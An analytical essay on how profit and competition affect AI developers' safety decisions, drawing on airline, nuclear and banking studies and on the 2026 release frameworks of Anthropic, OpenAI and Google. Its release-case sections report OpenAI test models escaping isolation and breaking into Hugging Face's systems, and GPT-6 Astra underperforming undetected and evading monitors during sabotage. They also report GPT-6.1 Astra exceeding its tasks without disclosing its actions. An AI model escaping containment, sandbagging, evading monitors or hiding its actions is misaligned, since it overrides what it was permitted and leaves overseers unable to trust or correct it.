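A later study found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit goal, and 7% less likely for every 10% by which results differed from that goal in either direction. One possible reason is that a manager just short of a target can reach it by saving a little on safety, while one far short can't. If AI developers behave similarly, one just short of a quarterly revenue target might be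 more tempted to cut testing short than one with enormous losses.

The airline results are most useful for understanding AI failures that customers notice. An aircraft crash harms the airline's own customers, and an airline with a bad safety record can lose passengers and staff and pay more for insurance. If poor profits weaken safety even under those conditions, they could weaken it more where the victims have no dealings with the company. But the effect at large airlines is too uncertain to predict much about AI developers worth more than a trillion dollars.

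### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear plants resemble AI developers in their costs. They are very expensive to build and cheap to run, so an owner loses a lot of money whenever a plant stands idle. Many US states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s. Price-regulated utilities then transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety for profit.

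*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved instead. Hausman compared the change in safety at the transferred reactors with the change at the others over the same period, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share. The figures below come from an earlier version, which covers 103 reactors, in her thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013).

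| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The figures in the last column are larger because the transferred reactors ran more of the time, so more could go wrong. The estimates in the middle column are imprecise, but they make a rise of more than about 6% in either shutdowns or enforcement actions unlikely. For the same output, the improvements in those two measures are statistically significant. Hausman also checked whether the new owners were hiding problems, and found fewer violations for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns.

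The likely explanation is that unsafe events became more expensive for the owner. When a reactor stopped, a regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power to its customers. A company selling at market prices had to absorb the lost income itself, so it had a stronger reason to maintain the reactor well. High fixed costs favoured safety because the events Hausman measured interrupt the sales that cover those costs.

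An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent any fault that would force it to withdraw a model. But a model can keep selling while a dangerous flaw goes unnoticed, and testing for the flaw before release delays sales. The nuclear result therefore applies better to keeping a released system reliable than to deciding when to release it. Nuclear plants also aren't in a race, because a plant doesn't lose its market by being a month late, and customers can't tell one company's electricity from another's.

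Hausman points out that nobody can observe the risk of a nuclear catastrophe directly. The events she counted cover much of the known risk inside a plant, but they could leave out poor security or careless storage of used fuel. A reactor can keep earning money despite either problem. These problems may be the closest parallels to the AI risks that worry researchers most, such as theft of a model or misuse by a customer.

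The owner's liability for a catastrophe was limited both before and after the transfer. In 2010, US law required owners to carry $375 million in private insurance, and then to pay about $112 million per reactor into a joint pool after an accident. The government would cover any further claims from the public. The improvement in safety therefore depended on the owner's incentive to avoid losses from ordinary breakdowns, and owed little to fear of liability for a catastrophe.

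### Banks with less to lose

Evidence from banking shows the effect of competition itself more clearly. This effect is hard to measure because a booming town attracts new banks and also leads existing ones to lend more, as Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains. Comparing towns with many and few banks would mix up the effects of competition and the boom.

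Carlson, Correia and Luck used nineteenth-century US banking rules to study competition in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022). Anyone opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much of the owners' capital as in a smaller town. Towns just above and just below that line were otherwise similar, but new banks could enter more easily in the smaller ones. They report that banks in the towns with easier entry lent more, which benefited the local economy, but also took more risk and were more likely to default.

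Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used another method to isolate changes in the competition that individual banks faced, and also found that more competition materially raised their risk. Competition reduced banks' profits and their charter value, which is the value to owners of the right to stay in business. Banks also moved into riskier services. These findings support the argument, also found in the models of shared catastrophe, that a firm with fewer future profits to protect takes more risk.

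But competition may make a whole banking system safer by removing its weakest banks. Carlson and Mitchener, in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, studied US banks in the 1920s and 1930s, when only some states let a bank open branches. Earlier research had found that states with branch banking had fewer bank failures, although individual banks with branches were more likely to fail. Carlson and Mitchener's explanation is that branches increased competition, which forced weak banks out.

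That argument is harder to apply to AI. When a weak bank closes before a crisis, the system loses a source of danger and the bank's customers can move to a stronger one. But an AI developer may go bankrupt because it tested for longer than its rivals, as the earlier examples showed, so the firm that closes is not necessarily the most dangerous one. Insolvency is also the disaster that bank regulators want to prevent, whereas an AI developer can cause a catastrophe while it is highly profitable.

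The bank studies are the best evidence here that competition can cause risk-taking, because their methods separate competition from other influences. They are weaker evidence about how large the effect is in AI, because the rewards for risk differ. A bank that takes more risk collects higher interest until something goes wrong, while a developer that skips a test gains earlier sales and perhaps a first-mover advantage.

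### How far the evidence carries over to AI

All these studies had to measure something more common than a catastrophe. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged one fatal accident every six years, and even 30 years of data gave her an imprecise estimate of how profits affect fatal accidents. AI developers have a much shorter record. If ten developers each operated for four years without causing a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of about 7% for each developer. Researchers can count smaller AI incidents, but these may become rarer as a company becomes more reliable without the risk of catastrophe falling too.

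The studies also differ in who gets hurt. In the race experiment, a setback cost only the player who had taken the risk, and only a few pounds. The experiment can't show whether people would be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if somebody else bore the harm. Its most transferable finding is probably that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe move, which resembles how people behave in many other repeated games. But the players saw every move, whereas real developers would first have to find out what their rivals were doing.

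Regulation makes it harder to apply the airline and nuclear results to AI. US aviation inspectors enforce minimum standards, and Rose suggests that closer supervision might explain why profits have no clear effect on safety at the largest airlines. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at plants and can shut a reactor down, so owners can lose income over a safety violation that would not have stopped the reactor by itself. Deregulation changed who owned the reactors and how they earned money, but left the safety rules in place. Hausman's findings are therefore evidence that the profit motive can work well alongside strict safety rules, but not that it could replace them.

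Airlines and nuclear operators have also had time to learn from accidents. In Rose's data, an extra 2.5 billion miles of flying experience was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents, although she found no clear effect of experience on total accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants and share good practice, because they realised that one company's accident could close everyone's plants. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing each other's accidents, but they replace their main models within months, while a reactor runs for decades with much the same design. Lessons from one AI model may therefore not apply to the next, and the first catastrophe could be too large for developers to learn from it.

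## How do AI developers decide on releases in practice?

AI developers have no long accident record to learn from, so the leading ones have written rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic and OpenAI can each change their own rules, and in 2026 both had to apply them to models they considered dangerous.

### What the rules require

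OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that would significantly increase an existing danger reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that creates a new kind of danger reaches the "Critical" threshold. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

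OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group studies test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for models that could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
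- sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily and gives them access to sensitive systems;
- replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the speed of AI progress.

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

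Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar to OpenAI's. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after a company governance body accepted the argument that it was safe. Google also warned that its use of these protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its tests combine automated checks with specialists who try to get around the safeguards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

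The table sorts the main rules into caps on risk, cost-benefit tests, and comparisons with the risk that other developers already create.

| Developer | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a High model only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Cap |
| OpenAI | Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards | Cap |
| OpenAI | May accept weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones | Comparison |
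| Google DeepMind (2025) | Release a dangerous model generally only after a governance body accepts the safety argument | Cap |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Don't train or release a dangerous model unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Cap |
| Anthropic, since then | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Weighing |
| Anthropic, since then | May argue that its own systems add little to the existing risk | Comparison |
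| Anthropic, since then | Delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its rivals are careful | Cap that depends on rivals |

None of these caps is numerical. Telser's rule requires both a definition of disaster and a maximum probability of it, but OpenAI provides only the definition. The people who decide on a release also decide what "sufficiently" means, so they can change the actual cap without changing the document.

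### When a rival's conduct changes the rules

Before OpenAI can accept weaker safeguards, it has to confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's conditions are mostly procedural. If a comparison with rivals is a major part of its case for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. It does not have to remain more protective than anyone else.

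The strength of such an argument depends on the kind of danger. Suppose rivals' systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the developer's own system carries 1%. If the risks are independent, a release raises the total from 10% to 10.9%, so the rivals' recklessness is almost no excuse. But if four-fifths of the harm from the developer's system would happen anyway, because attackers would use a rival's model instead, the release adds only about 0.2 percentage points. The argument therefore works better for misuse than for a model that escapes human control, since one escaped model doesn't replace another. Even with misuse, five developers with equally capable models could each truthfully say that stopping alone would change little.

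A rival's conduct can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If a rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy just as cheaply, Anthropic promises to try to match it, though not necessarily to delay a release until it has. It promises an actual delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those past the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
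- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when a return-maximiser is under the most pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cut its precautions when a rival was close behind, and the first promise lets Anthropic do the same. The second promise resembles the copying strategy in the race experiment, except that a player there could start safe and then copy, while Anthropic commits only after it has evidence about everyone else, so no developer would have to commit first if all of them did this.

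### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, capped risk. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy set the protections required at each level of capability and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development.

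On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment, describing the reason as a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

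Anthropic eased its safety restrictions partly for reasons unrelated to its rivals. It had come to think that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

The old promise limited the risk of a catastrophe from the developer's own systems, while the main argument for dropping it concerns the risk of a catastrophe from anywhere in the industry. A developer can reduce one risk while increasing the other, so this is a legitimate reason to change a rule. But it doesn't show that pausing while others continue would be harmful. In Gan's calculation, the risk fell from 75% to 57% when one of three developers slowed down sharply, even though the other two kept racing. Anthropic gave up the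 promise because it expected a dangerous race, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has largely given up hard barriers to release. In their place are arguments that only Anthropic itself has to find reasonable.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause even when neither of its two promises applies, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It later decided to delay a training run for at least six weeks, which shows that it can slow down without being obliged to. But a rival can't rely on a pause that Anthropic hasn't promised.

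### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Before it had finished tightening its controls, it also faced the possibility that GPT-6 Astra would be its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

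The dates below come from three 2026 OpenAI documents: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
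| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Tests led by experts gave strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

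OpenAI responded with several layers of protection. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. The standard version refuses even to write a demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI also monitors the model for unauthorised actions, and estimated in its own research that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

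Some of the evidence about Astra's behaviour was reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

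Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. Even a model that passes 300 independent tests could have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to move quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of OpenAI's own comparisons. OpenAI could have lost that lead if it had delayed the release for long. It released Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical.

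Whether OpenAI kept to its framework is debatable. In 2025 it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work. When it released Astra 16 days later, it relied on the existing framework and described the safeguards it had chosen for this model. It had also continued some of Astra's development under stricter controls.

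OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it specified them during those weeks. But it would then have written the standard when it already had a valuable model that needed to meet it. A company in that position has an obvious incentive to choose a standard its model can pass.

Many of Astra's safeguards work only because OpenAI runs the model on computers it controls. A developer that lets people download a model can't watch what they do with it or cut off their access. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that testers do the same before any release of a model's weights. If a downloadable model reached Astra's level without comparable protection, OpenAI could invoke its clause on rivals and consider loosening its own safeguards.

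### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had overstepped its tasks and had not always disclosed its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its task may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, Jain said.

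Besides the risk of losing customers, the timing gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. It also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that AI companies already faced growing scrutiny because their experimental systems had caused security breaches. Releasing a more deceptive model soon afterwards could have cost OpenAI money.

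OpenAI has since made its process more formal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before the model is released to the public. It says its new requirements slow down releases.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, which probably reduced its sales, but perhaps by less than it seems. The company was short of computing capacity, so restricting one model left more capacity for customers using its other models.

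### How well can a developer estimate the risk?

In all these decisions, a developer had to judge whether the remaining risk was small enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to do this. Among other dangers, it covers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

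Anthropic argues, in part, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a study of its actual training methods, and tests of the finished models. The combined strength of this evidence depends on whether all four lines could fail for the same reason. If each had a 50% chance of missing a misaligned model, all four would miss it about 6% of the time if they failed independently, but 50% of the time if the same blind spot caused every failure. Anthropic acknowledges one possible blind spot, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

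Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had not published, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

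The review was limited because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the same argument may not apply to its successor. Anthropic's report covered models up to mid-July, and the company released new ones in September and November.

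METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's assessment of AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. This makes Anthropic's two promises to delay more relevant, but neither seems to apply while rivals are close behind and nobody can show that all of them have contained the risk.

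Uncertainty on this scale makes even a numerical cap hard to apply. Suppose a developer's best estimate of the risk is 0.5%, but the true figure could be five times higher or lower. Under a 1% cap, it may release the model if it uses its best estimate, but not if it uses the upper end of the range, 2.5%. Telser's rule doesn't settle which figure to use, because it assumes that the decision-maker knows the probability. A developer that wants to be cautious has to say which figure it will use, and none of the current rules specifies this.

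### Does any developer put safety first?

No major developer puts safety first in the strict sense. A developer that minimised the risk of a catastrophe caused by its own systems would never release anything, and all the major developers sell their models. One that minimised the risk of a catastrophe caused by any firm's systems might stay in the market, as Anthropic does, if it expected a less careful firm to take its place. But Anthropic's stated aim is for its models to do the world more good than harm. Unlike maximising returns, this counts other people's losses, and unlike putting safety first, it allows more risk if the benefit is large enough. OpenAI's framework is closer to Telser's rule, because it caps risk and leaves the company free to pursue other goals below the cap.

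However, written aims don't prove what drives a company's decisions, because a reputation for safety is commercially valuable. It can attract customers and staff, and may help keep regulators away. According to thezvi, when Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's criticisms, he pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the sacrifices he had listed. His list also included supporting export controls and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

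Behaviour is therefore useful evidence of sincerity when a company that cared only about its reputation would be much less likely to show it. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or reputation-seeking. If a sincere company would accept a short delay 90% of the time and a reputation-seeking one 80% of the time, seeing such a delay raises the probability that the company is sincere to only 53%. If the figures for a very expensive delay are 50% and 5%, seeing one raises the probability to 91%.

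Most of the documented delays in 2026 were short. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic well under 1% of its cash and short-term investments, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might think the delay worthwhile.

Precautions that outsiders can't see would be more informative, since they do little for a company's image. OpenAI's record on these is mixed. Before the Hugging Face breach, it did not monitor all the training and testing in which its models could use tools. It says it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, and it has since extended the monitoring at considerable cost. Calvin criticises Anthropic because the compliance framework that supplements its main policy has no binding rules for models the company uses internally.

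Employees see more of these decisions than outsiders do. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thinks new rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. It also disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but Robinson gave up a senior position and knew the safety evidence well.

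Anthropic let METR publish harsh criticism, which counts slightly in Anthropic's favour because a company that wanted only praise could have used its veto. But a company seeking a good reputation might also have allowed publication, because a good review does little for a company's reputation if everyone knows the company would suppress a bad one.

A company's behaviour tells us more when following its own rule is about to hurt its business. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when it expected the promise to put it at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI settled its safeguards for Critical models when its first such model was nearly ready to sell. Both companies may have sincerely believed that they were making better decisions, but a return-maximising firm would have had reason to do the same. It would be stronger evidence of conviction if a developer crossed one of its own thresholds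 and still waited many months to release, knowing that a rival was about to do so, but no major developer did this in 2026.

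## Which measures bring return-maximising decisions closer to cautious ones?

A return-maximiser will wait if waiting brings a higher return, whatever it thinks about safety. In the timing model, its decision depends on how much it would lose in a catastrophe, how much it gains by releasing before its rival, and what it expects that rival to do. Governments, insurers, customers and the developers themselves can change these conditions.

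### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability changes the cost of a catastrophe to the developer. Choi and colleagues work out how much liability would lead a lone developer to make the choice that is best for society. A safe system earns the developer 1 in each period and gives its customers a further benefit, C. An unsafe system does total harm D, of which the developer pays L. If λ is the probability that the system is unsafe and the test is perfect, the developer prefers releasing at once to testing first when

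(1 − λ) − λL > 0

and society is better off with an immediate release when

(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD > 0

Dividing the second condition by 1 + C gives the first, with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The developer therefore makes the choice that is best for society if

L = D / (1 + C)

The formula also holds for imperfect tests, which change the expected liability and the expected harm in the same proportion.

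For example, suppose a system has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and a catastrophe would do harm worth 2,000. If the system is safe, the developer gains 1 and its customers gain 3. The developer gets a quarter of the benefit, so the right liability is a quarter of the harm, or 500. Releasing immediately would then earn the developer 0.99 on average but add 5 in expected liability, so it tests first. If the developer had to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit, it would sometimes hold back a system that was worth releasing.

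The formula corrects the choice of a lone developer, or of two that coordinate, but rivals may still race. In the earlier example, where each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the right liability is 5 if C is 3 and D is 20. With that liability, both firms still released early when k, the market share that an early firm keeps, was 0.8. Raising liability to about 6.2 would end that race.

Choi and colleagues also suggest dealing with the race through public support for freely downloadable models, which would give customers cheaper alternatives and so reduce the first-mover advantage. But developers can't recall downloadable models, so this policy could reduce one danger and increase another. Another suggestion is to give academic researchers more computing power and data, which could lead to more varied systems that would be less likely to share flaws. Choi and colleagues doubt that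 governments can change these conditions enough, and think that direct rules on release may be necessary.

Liability deters a firm less if it would go bankrupt before paying the full damages. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Suppose the developer in the example with a 1% risk is worth only 50. Whether a court orders it to pay 500 or 5,000, its owners lose 50 at most. Their expected loss from an immediate release is 0.5, which is less than the 0.99 they expect to earn, so they release without testing.

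The rarer the catastrophe, the more a developer must own before the threat of paying for it changes its decision. At a 20% risk, the developer tests first if it stands to lose more than four periods' profit, but at a 1% risk it must stand to lose more than 99 periods' profit.

### Requiring insurance

An insurer can charge for a risk before the catastrophe happens. Suppose the law requires the developer worth 50 to buy insurance for the full 500. An insurer that covers its expected costs would charge 5 for an untested system and almost nothing for one that had passed a perfect test. The developer would then test first, even though it could not pay 500 itself.

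Insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has tested the system properly. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, testing saves the developer nothing. A developer with insurance is then less careful than one without, because it no longer risks its own 50 either. Economists call this moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is about when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions for cover, make it pay part of any loss, and refuse claims if it breaks the policy's terms. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout expects these efforts to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because the market does little to prevent such harm.

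Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes priced risks too low to win business, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. A law that only required every AI company to have some insurance could lead to the same failures.

Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure only against the catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but that company did not pay for the study.

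A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, could also give each developer a reason to want its rivals inspected. In the timing model, a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival causes a catastrophe, but as part-owner of the insurer it would have to help pay. However, no insurer could pay for the very worst catastrophes, and the insurer would still have to estimate a risk that developers themselves struggle to measure.

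### What customers will pay for

Businesses that build AI into their products have their own reasons to want it reliable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot and lose its reputation if the chatbot gave customers bad legal advice. The agency can pay for extra safety training itself or pay the developer more for a safer model.

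In Tsoy's model, more safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. Suppose the number of accidents is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If each accident becomes twice as expensive, a firm that pays for its own safety training buys about 59% more data, and accidents fall by about 21%. Fines for accidents could have the same effect as a loss of reputation.

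Competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a more reliable product takes sales from rivals. But fierce competition can reduce their profits so much that they have less reason to invest.

The developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs the developer 20 and is worth 10 to each of three agencies. If the developer can raise each agency's fee by only 5, it would earn only 15, so it doesn't make the improvement, although the agencies would gain 30. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more when customers pay a subscription than when they pay for each use, partly because per-use charges make them use the model less.

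The model excludes catastrophes. Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, so their demand for safety makes ordinary failures more costly to the developer, but not a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people. That demand reduces catastrophic risk only where the same work prevents both kinds of harm, as better control over an agent's actions might.

### How safety rules can backfire

A government can require a minimum level of safety instead of relying on prices. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement can make systems less safe than no requirement would. The paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as health care. Each can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

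Suppose that without regulation the developer brings safety up to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. The developer could save money by stopping at 2, but the specialist might then stop at 4, which would reduce the revenue they share. Now the government requires the specialist to reach 5. The developer can stop at 2, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The finished product has a safety level of 5 instead of 6, and still meets the requirement. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the model.)

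Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum safety standard can make AI less safe if it applies only to the companies that adapt a developer's general-purpose model. This happens only when the standard is no higher than the safety level the developer and those companies would have reached anyway. It doesn't happen if the standard applies only to the developer. Stronger standards for both can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less in response.

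Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's analysis, if the developer invests less in safety, the firms that use its AI model invest enough more to keep total safety at the level that suits them. Minimum standards never reduce safety, although strict ones lower profits and may drive the developer out of the market. The results differ because the two economic models make different assumptions about costs, competition and how the companies share their income. But in both, a rule that applies only to the developer never makes the finished product less safe. A rule to prevent catastrophe has to apply to the developer anyway, since an AI model can be dangerous before any customer adapts it.

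Safety improvements can also lead people to take more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. In principle, the riskier behaviour can cancel some or all of the improvement, or even leave the overall risk higher than before.

The last case sounds odd, but a simple example produces it. A developer's existing business is worth 1, and deploying AI with boldness x adds x to that value. It keeps everything if there is no catastrophe, which has probability

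e^(−x/S)

where S is the quality of its safety measures. The developer's expected return is highest when x = S − 1. If S is 1, it deploys nothing new and runs no risk. If S is 2, it chooses a boldness of 1 and accepts a 39% risk. If S rises to 4, it chooses a boldness of 3, and the risk rises to 53%. Better safety measures have made a catastrophe more likely, because they made bold deployment more profitable.

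If a regulator had held boldness at 1, the same improvement would have cut the risk from 39% to 22%. Safety research and limits on deployment therefore work better together. The offset is also smaller when a developer is already deploying as boldly as it can, because it can't respond by becoming bolder. In the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, better safeguards made each use of the model safer, but they also let OpenAI sell a model that it considered too dangerous to release without them.

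### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 tried to change the race itself. The table shows what each would do to a return-maximiser's decision.

| Measure | Gain from being first | Cost of a catastrophe to the developer | What rivals can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in each company | Unchanged | Unchanged | More, if evaluators report breaches |
| Common limits on capability | Smaller while all comply | Unchanged | More, if companies publish their scores |
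| White House Accord | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little more |
| Regulators that can block releases | Smaller, if all rivals are covered | Unchanged, apart from any fines | More, if decisions are public |

None of these measures makes a developer pay more for the harm it does, so they would complement liability and insurance.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei's reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), are that AI is speeding up the development of its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that even an extra year or two for safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.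 Gan's calculation, in which a shared delay of up to a year cut the risk considerably, gives this some support.

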